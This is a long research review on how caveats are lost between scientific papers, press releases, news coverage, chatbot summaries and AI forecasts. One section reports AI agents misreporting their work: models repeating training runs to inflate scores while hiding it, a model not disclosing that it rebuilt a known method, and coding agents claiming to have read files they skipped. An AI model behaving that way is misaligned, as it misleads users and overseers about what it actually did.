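The replication again found no clear evidence that exaggeration attracts more coverage. But Bratton and colleagues describe a Dutch study of 129 press releases, which found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to lead to news. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 2.04, so the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to a doubling. The British results have wide confidence intervals, so they are also compatible with a modest effect.

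The share of British press releases about animal or laboratory research that drew conclusions about people beyond those in the paper fell from 36% in the 2011 sample to 21% in the later one. From May 2014 most of these universities had signed an agreement on openness about animal research, which committed them to mention the animals in press releases. "In mice" is a restricted-setting caveat, so this may be a case where institutions agreed to state a condition and then did so more often. But the study had no comparison group of universities that had not signed.

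The team also checked whether its first Cardiff paper had changed press releases. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared the six months after that paper appeared with the same months a year earlier. The share of press releases that overstated a causal claim fell from 28% to 13%. Because the coders knew the study's purpose, software removed the years from the texts before they read them.

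The fall may have had nothing to do with the paper. With a similar definition, the rate in 2011 was 19%, so 2014 may just have been a bad year. In the news, overstatement fell from 30% to 20%, a difference that could be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues point out that a smaller fall in the news is what they would expect. If about 70% of stories overstate when the press release does and 15% when it does not, the expected rates are

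0.70 × 28% + 0.15 × 72% ≈ 30% in 2014, and

0.70 × 13% + 0.15 × 87% ≈ 22% in 2015.

Under these assumptions, halving overstatement in press releases would reduce it in the news by only about a quarter, because reporters also overstate claims that the releases state accurately.

This study left out papers that already made a causal claim from correlational data, an estimated 40% of the 168 that otherwise qualified. This suggests that a comparison with the paper can miss a lot of exaggeration.

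### Measuring certainty by computer

Coding by hand limits researchers to hundreds of papers. Computational linguists have trained language models to rate sentences instead, which allows much larger samples. Three such studies seem at first to contradict one another.

In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) asked trained readers to rate how certain each of roughly 2,000 findings sounded on a six-point scale, then trained a model to predict those ratings. They applied the model to 6,586 findings that appeared both in a paper's abstract and in a news story. On average, the news versions scored as less certain, whereas critics of science journalism usually say that news makes findings sound more certain.

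*Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (Wright, Pei and colleagues, 2022) compared news with the full text of papers, using 1.1 million matched pairs of sentences. News stories again played down findings from abstracts, but overstated findings from limitations sections. The result for abstracts does not independently confirm the earlier one, because Wright and colleagues measured certainty with the model that Pei and Jurgens had built.

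*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) relied mainly on human readers with degrees in the relevant field. They rated about 800 pairs, each matching a finding in a paper with a report of it in a news story or tweet. The reported version was more certain than the original in 43.5% of computer science pairs, compared with 29% to 32% in medicine, psychology and biology. Tweets and news stories raised certainty equally often, in about 33% of pairs. But tweets were more general than the paper in 67.4% of pairs, compared with 42.5% for news.

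### How all three results can hold

Wright and colleagues give the example of a paper which reported that eating more magnesium is associated with a lower risk of stroke, heart failure, diabetes and death. The news version was that foods rich in magnesium "may have health benefits". The word "may" makes this less certain than the original, and replacing four specific outcomes with "health benefits" makes it more general. A tweet about the paper, "#Magnesium saves lives", is more general still, more certain, and causal. The news story would count as cautious in a study of certainty but as a distortion in a study of generality.

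Whether a claim gains or loses certainty also depends on where in the paper it comes from. Authors put their most confident sentences in the abstract and their most doubtful ones in the limitations section. If a journalist rewrites both in the same moderately confident style, the claims from the abstract will lose certainty and those from the limitations section will gain it, even if the journalist doesn't mean to exaggerate or play down anything. The result for limitations sections is more relevant to caveats, since researchers put many of them there.

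Some of the change in certainty has little to do with caveats. Pei and Jurgens found that news stories were especially likely to be vague about numbers, using words such as "roughly". A reporter who turns 87.5% into "nearly 90%" makes the sentence less certain without explaining how the researchers obtained the score. Pei and Jurgens identified findings in the news by looking for verbs such as "find" and "conclude", so their method would miss a headline such as "AI beats doctors".

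Wührl and colleagues found that the certainty of a finding changed in 60% of the pairs of papers and reports. It rose in about 33%, so it must have fallen in about 27%. Reports therefore raised certainty only slightly more often than they lowered it. The sample also overstates how often reports change a finding, because the researchers had removed pairs in which the report was almost identical to the paper.

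### When annotators disagree

The people who rated the sentences often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In the study by Wührl and colleagues, kappa for certainty averaged 0.20 and was lowest for computer science, at 0.15, among the four fields. Pei and Jurgens trained their raters through several rounds of practice and discussion, and the raters agreed much more, scoring 0.67 on a related measure. Wright and colleagues reached 0.52 to 0.57 on the simpler question of whether two sentences described the same finding.

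When readers disagree about how certain a sentence sounds, a study can record a change in certainty where there was none. Suppose a paper and a news story state a finding with equal certainty, and readers rate each sentence "certain" 70% of the time and "somewhat certain" 30% of the time. The news story will get the higher rating in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of such pairs and the lower rating in another 21%. Wührl and colleagues combined several people's ratings, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

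The low agreement casts particular doubt on the high figure for computer science, because less reliable ratings would produce more apparent changes in that field than in the others. The figure is also based on only 168 pairs, so its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 51%. Even if the difference between fields is real, the category covers all of computer science, not just AI.

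Results from the largest samples depend on how accurately the models rate the findings. Wührl and colleagues applied their trained models to 72,032 findings in tweets, and the models rated the great majority as stated with more certainty than in the paper. Human readers had given only a third of tweets that rating. The human figure is probably closer to the truth, because the models' ratings often differed from the human ratings they were meant to reproduce.

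The larger samples are more useful for comparing groups of writers. Wright and colleagues found that press releases and science and technology outlets stayed closer to the paper than general news did. On Twitter, organisations' accounts kept more of the original information, while verified users and those with many followers changed more of it.

These methods would miss many of the caveats in the AI case histories. "o3 scored 87.5%" is as certain as "o3 scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power". The second sentence only adds a condition, and if a writer put that condition in the next sentence instead, a comparison of matched sentences would not find it. The measure of generality comes closest to capturing such caveats, and computer science looks better on it than on certainty. Reports on computer science were more general than the paper in 42.9% of pairs, the lowest share of the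 four fields, and less general in 30.4%, the highest share.

### Who speaks in news about AI

Researchers who study news about AI have mostly counted sources and measured tone. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, summarises a 2018 Reuters Institute study of British media by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues. Nearly 60% of the articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cites a Canadian study that found few critical voices, and a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive coverage.

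Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found a more cautious tone in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. They coded 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Few articles made grandiose promises, and more of them described AI as a disappointment. The tone varied greatly with the people the reporter quoted:

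| People quoted about an AI product | Articles | Mainly positive | Mainly negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in it | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake in it | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The subject of a story may explain part of the difference in balance between stories that quote an outsider and those that don't. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally quote the company and describe what the product is for, while a story about a surveillance scandal may quote only critics. Reporters could also be critical without an outside source. In *The New York Times*, 38% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake still emphasised drawbacks, because the journalists raised problems themselves. The figure for *The Wall Street Journal* was 7%.

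The British and American results are compatible, because companies can decide what the news is about while reporters remain cautious about it. The two studies also cover different countries and years. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises research by João Magalhães and Rik Smit on leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. They too found less hype than critics had assumed, but they argue that the newspapers presented AI as inevitable, which served the interests of large technology companies. A larger study, *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, examined 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024 and found that language describing AI systems as if they had minds was present but not dominant.

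An article's tone does not show whether it includes a result's caveats. Even an enthusiastic article can state them all. Vicsek and colleagues found that 53% of articles mentioned shortcomings of AI, far more than the 14% to 18% of health stories with a caveat in the Cardiff data. But they counted any remark about AI's limits, such as a comment that today's systems can be clunky. An article can include that comment and still omit that the system in its headline had 32 attempts at each problem.

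### Conditions missing from papers about AI

Some caveats never reach a press officer because the paper does not contain them. Medical researchers have been checking AI papers for missing caveats for longer than most other researchers. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, a 2020 review by Nagendran and colleagues of studies comparing deep learning systems with clinicians set the pattern for later audits. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* describes a systematic review of AI systems that diagnose disease from medical images, in which most of the studies were not randomised, had a high risk of bias and did not follow reporting standards.

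Newer audits cover language models. Ko and colleagues (2025), whose results Gringras and Salahshoor report, checked 159 medical papers from leading journals for basic details of the test:

| Detail | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Version of the model | 96.9% |
| Date of the test | 50.9% |
| Exact wording of the prompt | 49.1% |
| How the researchers dealt with random variation in the answers | 15.1% |
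| Whether the model could search the web | 6.3% |

Almost every paper named the model, but few gave the conditions that could most change its score.

Other reviews reached similar conclusions. Chen and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 papers that evaluated language models in clinical medicine, but only 19 were randomised trials that followed patients or doctors forward in time. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence* reviewed 27 studies of AI systems that look for swelling at the back of the eye. Most of the studies fell short of a standard checklist, especially in their results sections. Most also lacked the clinical and demographic information a reader would need to judge whether the system would work on other patients.

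Gringras and Salahshoor's own audit of 18,574 papers in several fields shows that caveats are also lost between a paper's full text and its abstract. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts stated the reasoning setting, and only 2.2% of abstracts did. The two figures come from different sets of papers, since the audit had the full text of only about a quarter of them, but this probably doesn't explain a tenfold difference. Many readers, including journalists, see only the abstract. The odds that an abstract drew a conclusion about AI in general also rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

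The audit also tested for an asymmetry between favourable and unfavourable findings and did not confirm one. This fits the impression from the case histories that successes and failures lose much the same caveats, but it does not prove that there is no difference.

Gringras and Salahshoor had too many papers to code by hand, so they used a language model for most of the coding. They compared the answers of three models on a sample of 150 papers, but this check would miss any mistakes that all three models make. Their search also found only an estimated 60% of the relevant papers in the part of the literature where they could test it.

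### What transfers from health news to AI

No published study appears to have taken a large sample of AI lab announcements, listed the caveats in the technical documents and recorded what happened to each one in the news. The Cardiff studies follow the whole path from paper to news, but on a different subject. The studies of AI examine either news coverage or papers, without tracing caveats from one to the other.

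The most important difference between the two fields is who writes each document. Outside reviewers check a university scientist's paper before a medical journal publishes it, and press officers at the university or the journal write the press release. An AI lab is often the author, the publisher and the press office, and may release its system card and announcement on the same day. The technical document is then a weaker baseline, because nobody outside the company had to approve it. OpenAI's bar exam percentile would not have counted as exaggeration under the Cardiff method, because it was the same in the technical report and the announcement.

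Companies may also be disclosing less in the documents that coverage is compared against. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 to 40 over two editions. If companies write down fewer conditions, a comparison of documents will find fewer lost caveats, and coverage could appear to become more accurate while readers learn less.

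Competition may also contribute to overstatement. In the Cardiff data, 21% of journal press releases overstated causal claims, compared with 33% of university press releases. Sumner and colleagues suggest that journals face less competitive pressure because there are few elite ones and newsrooms already follow their publication dates. AI labs compete for customers and investors as well as headlines, so they could overstate claims at a rate closer to that of universities, or higher.

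Technology reporters probably share health reporters' tendency to copy the first text, because they are also short of time. The Next Web, for example, repeated the misleading ARC-AGI-3 comparison in OpenAI's table. But any health reporter can add the stock caveat "correlation does not prove causation" unprompted, as many in the Cardiff sample apparently did. The conditions of an AI test are different each time, so a reporter is less likely to supply them if the announcement omits them.

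The result about coverage applies differently to AI labs. About half of the press releases on causal claims in the Cardiff study led to no news story, so a press officer had reason to worry that a caveat might keep a study out of the news. A leading lab's new model will be in the news anyway, so a caveat puts little coverage at risk. The lab may worry more about losing a customer or an investor, and the Cardiff studies did not measure that.

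The missing study would not be very expensive. At Cardiff's pace, one person could code 100 announcements and their coverage in 300 to 400 hours, and a second person could repeat the work to measure agreement. If the gap were as wide as in health news, 46% against 10%, a few dozen unrelated stories in each group would be enough to detect it. Stories about the same launch resemble one another, so the study would need more. The researchers would have to choose the announcements before looking at the coverage, code headlines separately from articles, and record each condition individually, since a story can mention the cost of a score but omit the number of attempts.

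## Experiments with press releases, readers and chatbots

The Cardiff counts could not show whether a caveat in a press release causes reporters to include one. To test this, researchers have to randomly vary the wording of press releases.

### A randomised trial of press releases

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, did this with nine British press offices at universities, journals and research funders. The offices sent in their health press releases just before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned 312 of them to four groups:

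| Group | Press releases | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 89 | Replace one unimportant word, such as "beverage" with "drink" |
| Wording | 64 | Match the headline and main claim to the strength of the evidence |
| Statement | 79 | Add a sentence on whether the study can show cause and effect |
| Both | 80 | Make both changes |

The wording change could make a claim weaker or stronger. A press release about an experiment could say that wine increases cancer risk, but one about a study that only observed people's habits should say that wine "may" increase it. Almost three quarters of the press releases were about observational studies, so the added sentence was usually a caveat. Press officers could accept, edit or reject each suggestion. Adams and colleagues then collected 2,257 news stories and coded them without knowing which group each came from.

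They compared the stories in two ways, first by the group they had assigned and then by what the press release actually contained when the office sent it out:

| Share of news | Change suggested | Not suggested | Present when sent | Absent when sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines that match the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| Main claims that match the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
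| Stories with a statement about cause | 15% | 10% | 20% | Under 1% |

Only the comparison by assigned group keeps the benefit of randomisation, and its differences are small. Chance could easily explain all of them except the difference in headlines, which came entirely from the group with both changes. In that group, 62% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% in the control group and 49% in the group with only the wording change.

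The differences are much larger when press releases are compared by their actual content, but they could have other causes, because press officers chose which suggestions to accept and rejected about four in ten of the suggested statements. Many press releases in the other groups already had a suitable statement. In 2014 and 2015, before the trial, fewer than 10% of the offices' press releases on observational studies warned that the study could not prove a cause. During the trial, more than 30% of the drafts included this warning before the researchers had suggested anything. Press officers may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching, or the offices that joined may already have been improving.

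As a result, the groups' press releases differed less than Adams and colleagues had intended. About 40% of press releases contained a statement about cause when the researchers had been assigned to suggest one, compared with 17% otherwise, a gap of 23 percentage points. If a statement in the press release causes 20% of the resulting stories to include one, the share of stories with a statement should differ between the groups by about 0.23 × 20 ≈ 5 points, which is the difference between the 15% and 10% in the table. The weak result by group is therefore what a real effect of this size would produce, but it is also compatible with no effect, so the trial supports the causal explanation but doesn't prove it.

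Reporters almost never explained the problem of cause and effect unless the press release did, and even then four out of five stories left the explanation out. In the earlier Cardiff counts, about 10% of stories qualified a causal claim that the press release had left unqualified, but those counts included much vaguer cautions. Reporters may add general warnings on their own but rely on the press release for precise limits. They kept cautious wording more often when it was part of the main claim. For observational studies, 64% of stories had a cautious main claim when the press release did, compared with 34% when it did not. If the same holds for AI, reporters are more likely to mention the number of attempts if the press release says "solved 81% of the problems when given 32 attempts at each" than if it says "solved 81%" and gives the attempts in a separate sentence.

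Adams and colleagues found no sign that caution reduced news coverage. Of the press releases for which the researchers had planned to suggest a statement about cause, 53% led to news, compared with 56% of the others. For the wording change, the figure was 55% in both groups, although the margin of error allows for a fall to about 46%. Press releases that actually contained a statement about cause led to news more often than those without one (66% against 52%), but the studies they described may have been better or more interesting.

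### How readers respond to caveats

Writers may also leave out caveats because they expect readers to find them dull or confusing. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) tested this expectation with nine short stories. In one, testosterone made people worse at judging emotions from photographs of eyes. The story had three versions, ending with no caveat, a general one (the scientists wanted more research before generalising) or a specific one, which added that the task was quite simple.

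The general caveat lowered readers' ratings of the researchers' confidence by about 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the specific one lowered them by about 19. Ratings of interest changed by less than one point, with a margin of error of about four points. Readers found all the versions about equally easy to understand. In a mock newsroom, neither caveats nor cautious headlines changed which press releases journalism students thought deserved publication.

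Readers seem to respond partly to the label "caveat". In another experiment, Bott and colleagues added an irrelevant technical detail to each story. In the testosterone story, the detail was that the hormone also increased activity in a certain part of the brain. Readers rated the researchers' confidence about 6 points lower when the detail was introduced as a caveat, but their ratings barely changed when it was introduced as an exciting development.

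A caveat can make readers more cautious without making them better informed. Bott and colleagues conclude that writers should include a caveat even if most readers will not understand it, but these readers became more doubtful because of a limitation that did not exist. Someone who reads that an AI system used "an adapted test setup" may likewise trust the score less without knowing whether the setup made the test unfair.

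Participants in the experiments were also unusually likely to notice caveats. They had to click through the whole story, and the researchers discarded answers from anyone who failed a memory question about it. A reader who sees only a headline, or stops halfway through an article, misses a caveat in the last sentence.

### Are cautious claims shared less?

On social media, hedged claims seem to spread slightly less. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rate how uncertain 2.2 million tweets about research sounded. When a tweet was one standard deviation more uncertain than that person's usual tweets, it received about 4% fewer retweets. People whose tweets were typically one standard deviation more uncertain than other people's received about 10% fewer. The more uncertain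 tweets may also have described weaker results, which could explain some of the difference.

Stavrova and colleagues had ChatGPT write a confident and a hesitant version of ten tweets, then showed them to 292 people. Participants were somewhat less willing to share the hesitant versions (by about 0.2 standard deviations) and trusted them less (by about 0.4). This does not settle how caution affects trust in general, because the paper cites earlier experiments in which admitting uncertainty made scientists seem less competent but more honest.

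The hesitant tweets were extreme. One said that a probiotic "might potentially enhance" the absorption of protein, while the confident version said that a study "unequivocally demonstrates" this. On the researchers' scale, where higher numbers mean more uncertainty, the hesitant versions averaged 5.19, close to the maximum of 5.54 among the 2.2 million real tweets. The confident versions averaged 3.32 and the real tweets 3.33, so despite words like "unequivocally", the confident versions were typical of how people tweet about research. The experiment therefore compared ordinary wording with almost the most hesitant wording in the sample. Adding a single "may" would probably have a smaller effect.

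Bott and colleagues may have found no loss of interest because they put the caveat in its own sentence after a complete story, whereas ChatGPT hedged the main claim itself. Many AI caveats differ from both, because they add a condition without making the claim sound less certain. A lab could therefore include the number of attempts in a social media post without sounding hesitant, though the post might still get less attention because the condition makes the result less impressive.

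### Chatbot summaries of research papers

Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, which came from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three ways in which a summary could make a finding broader:

- It could drop the people studied. One paper reported that false information about climate change had affected "participants' climate change beliefs". ChatGPT wrote that it undermines "individuals' beliefs".
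- It could move a finding from the past to the present tense. In one study, coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain type. ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them.
- It could turn a finding into advice. One paper said its results had implications for government communicators. Claude 2 wrote that they should consider more formal designs.

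A text counted as generalised if it contained at least one unrestricted claim, present-tense finding or recommendation of this kind. The coders agreed well, with kappa values of 0.79 to 0.95, much higher than in the studies that asked people how certain a sentence sounded. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20% were already generalised. The rates for the models' summaries of the same abstracts were mostly far higher:

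| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |

Peters and Chin-Yee overstate some of these differences. They write that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times as likely as the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion, but 39 is the odds ratio. Generalised conclusions appeared in 89% of the summaries and 20% of the abstracts, so the summaries were about 4.5 times as likely to contain one. Their own paper's abstract makes the same mistake when it says that models were "nearly five times more likely" than human experts to generalise.

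The comparison with human writers used 100 full medical papers that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were significantly more general than the papers, but the experts' summaries were not. Peters and Chin-Yee did not include the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts. They note that press officers may exaggerate more than experts who write for doctors, so the comparison does not show that chatbots are worse than press releases or newspapers.

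### Does a change of tense matter?

The rates in the table depend heavily on tense. In the detailed results for the four older models, the number of summaries that became generalised always equals the number that switched from past to present tense. This is because the definitions counted an unrestricted claim only if it was in the present tense, and advice is normally in the present tense too. For readers who consider the change of tense harmless, the more relevant measure is how often claims lost their restriction to the people or cases studied. With a simple request, this happened in 26% of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of 200 abstracts, but only 7% of Claude 2's.

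Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that the present tense is often justified, because people want to know what a finding means for them now. They checked only whether the original text had made the broader claims, not whether the evidence supported them. But some changes clearly removed useful information. One paper found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", without mentioning the doses, the period or the placebo. Readers may also disagree about how broadly such a claim applies. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unrestricted claims differently.

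In AI research, the past tense can be an important caveat. The version of o3 that ARC Prize tested in December 2024 scored 87.5%, but customers could buy only a weaker version, so "o3 scores 87.5%" would have misled them.

### Asking a chatbot to be accurate

The request for accuracy told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. Five of the six models tested with both requests on the medical abstracts then generalised more often, and DeepSeek's rate almost doubled. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may backfire, as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant does, but they did not test this explanation. They also tried only one wording, so another might work better.

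Asking a model to check its claims one by one may be more effective, as it was in the 2026 study of how models describe new research. Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend that developers instruct their chatbots to summarise results in the past tense. They found that models generalised less when developers turned off most of the randomness in their answers, though ordinary users often cannot change that setting.

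The tests ended in March 2025, and companies have since released several generations of models, so the rates may be wrong for the chatbots people use now. Newer versions were not reliably better in the tests. ChatGPT-4o generalised more than GPT-4 Turbo, and LLaMA 3.3 generalised more than LLaMA 2.

### When AI writes the technical document

AI systems now also run experiments and write the first report on them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train language models. The target was a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the paper on that method or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

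Neither model found anything comparable. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement by a generous count, or 15% after Epoch AI allowed for its slower training and excluded gains from repeated runs. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. But both models reported inflated results, obtained by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their working notes show they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

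Running a method many times and reporting only the best result can make a useless method look successful. If the scores of identical runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Readers can allow for this only if the report gives the number of runs. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats briefly and for only some of its measurements, and Sol's did not mention them. Both reports also described their methods as more original than they were.

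The caveat was therefore missing from the technical document itself, as with OpenAI's undefined percentile on the bar exam. A press officer, a reporter and a chatbot could all repeat such a report accurately and still mislead the public. Epoch AI found the problem because it had the models' notes and a record of every run. Human scientists can also repeat an experiment and publish only the best result, but such records could make AI-written research easier to audit than theirs.

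Two newer models probably knew the human method from their training data, and their reports were misleading too. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that method, but did not mention this in its report. Owen and Bye write that such reports "weren't directly untrue" but left out essential information. Epoch AI used a single research task, and Owen and Bye could not tell how much of the behaviour was due to deliberate cheating or confusion.

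A broader test suggests that the problem is common. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 AI agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared their final reports with records of what they had opened. In two thirds of the runs, the agent skipped some of the files. In about four fifths of those runs, it did not tell the user, and often claimed to have read everything. Just over half of all runs (2/3 × 4/5 ≈ 53%) therefore had an undisclosed gap. Agents that overclaimed were almost twice as likely to miss planted faults as those that had opened every file.

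EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports on a study of 135 full research papers written by nine AI agents. The researchers found integrity problems in 84% of the papers, and only three agents produced any paper that passed the integrity check. Integrity problems can include much more than a missing caveat, so the 84% figure does not measure how often caveats are lost.

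### How to test AI announcements

The experiments with press releases and readers used stories about health and general science, where caveats mostly warn that the evidence is weak. But many AI caveats describe the conditions of a test, and readers need to understand how those conditions affected the score. An experiment could show people OpenAI's comparison of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some would see the difference in test setups only in a footnote, some would read about it in the same sentence, and others would instead see both models' scores from the same setup. Researchers could then ask everyone how much they thought the newer model had improved. The answers would also show whether the caveat led some readers to wrongly conclude that there had been no progress.

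A randomised trial of real AI announcements would be much harder. Adams and colleagues could not get clear answers to most of their questions with 312 press releases, and a leading lab launches only a few major models a year. A lab could send different versions of one announcement to different reporters, but it would then be knowingly giving some of them a less informative version, and reporters copy one another. A mock newsroom with experienced technology journalists would avoid both problems.

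Chatbots are the easiest to test. Researchers could write fictional announcements, so that the results would not be in any model's training data, and place the number of attempts in the headline, the main text or a footnote. They could then ask chatbots to summarize the announcements and count how many summaries kept that number, for both flattering and unflattering results. Each test would take minutes, so researchers could repeat it whenever a company releases a new model.

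## What lost caveats do to forecasts

Forecasters use published results to estimate when AI systems will gain new abilities. A lost caveat can lead them to extend a trend without the conditions that define it, count a milestone as reached when a system has only reached an easier version, or assume a limit still holds after a newer system has overcome it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, which also ran the trial of experienced programmers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

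METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task, looks for cheating, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. For a task that takes people time t, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

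where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × 4^(−1/β), which is always shorter. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon only 25 minutes, according to figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted on LessWrong.

A model with a 50% success rate can succeed every time at some tasks and fail every time at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

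METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, and the pace has since increased. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its enlarged set had few tasks that the newest models could not do, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published results from a set with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The full title of METR's own post, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), includes the caveat that these abilities "are getting harder to measure", so even people who read only the title see it.

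### What METR warns readers about

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, and a computer can score the answers. The people METR times are new to the task, as a freelancer is on the first day, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do what an employee who knows the project does in a day. METR also found that agents do much worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR announced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where it wrote that models could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant and that the link to real-world impact was unclear.

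The figures are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated that errors in measuring how long the tasks take humans might inflate the best models' 50% horizons. The true values could be about 30% lower, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. A 30% reduction is about half a doubling, or two months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. A 60% reduction is about five months of progress.

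The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that nobody had completed. A large systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people, which could also change the growth rate.

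Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. So a straight line on METR's graph doesn't necessarily represent steady growth in ability.

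### How far a missing success rate moves a date

Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon one fifth as long, or 8 hours, which is close to GPT-5's ratio. A forecaster wants to know when models will manage 160-hour tasks, about a working month. To reach 160 hours, the 50% horizon has to double twice, while the 80% horizon has to double log2(20) ≈ 4.3 times, or log2(5) ≈ 2.3 more.

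| Doubling time | Months until 50% success | Months until 80% success | Months until 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 | 30 | 68 |
| 4 months | 8 | 17 | 39 |

A forecaster who misses the words "with 50% success" and assumes the AI is dependable will therefore predict dependable AI at least 9 to 16 months too early. The last column is only an illustration, because it extends METR's curve far beyond what its tasks can measure. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

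A forecast that omits the success rate can mislead readers about when AI will reach a capability, but not about how fast it is improving, since METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success. How much the difference in dates matters depends on how the AI is used. A 50% success rate may be enough if software can easily check each answer, but even 80% is too low if an undetected failure would cause serious harm.

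### The graph in the news

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a Google DeepMind engineer calls the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". According to the article, people on X repeatedly share screenshots of the graph, often to suggest that AI will soon replace many office workers. A screenshot can include the "50%" label but omit the explanation of what the tasks were.

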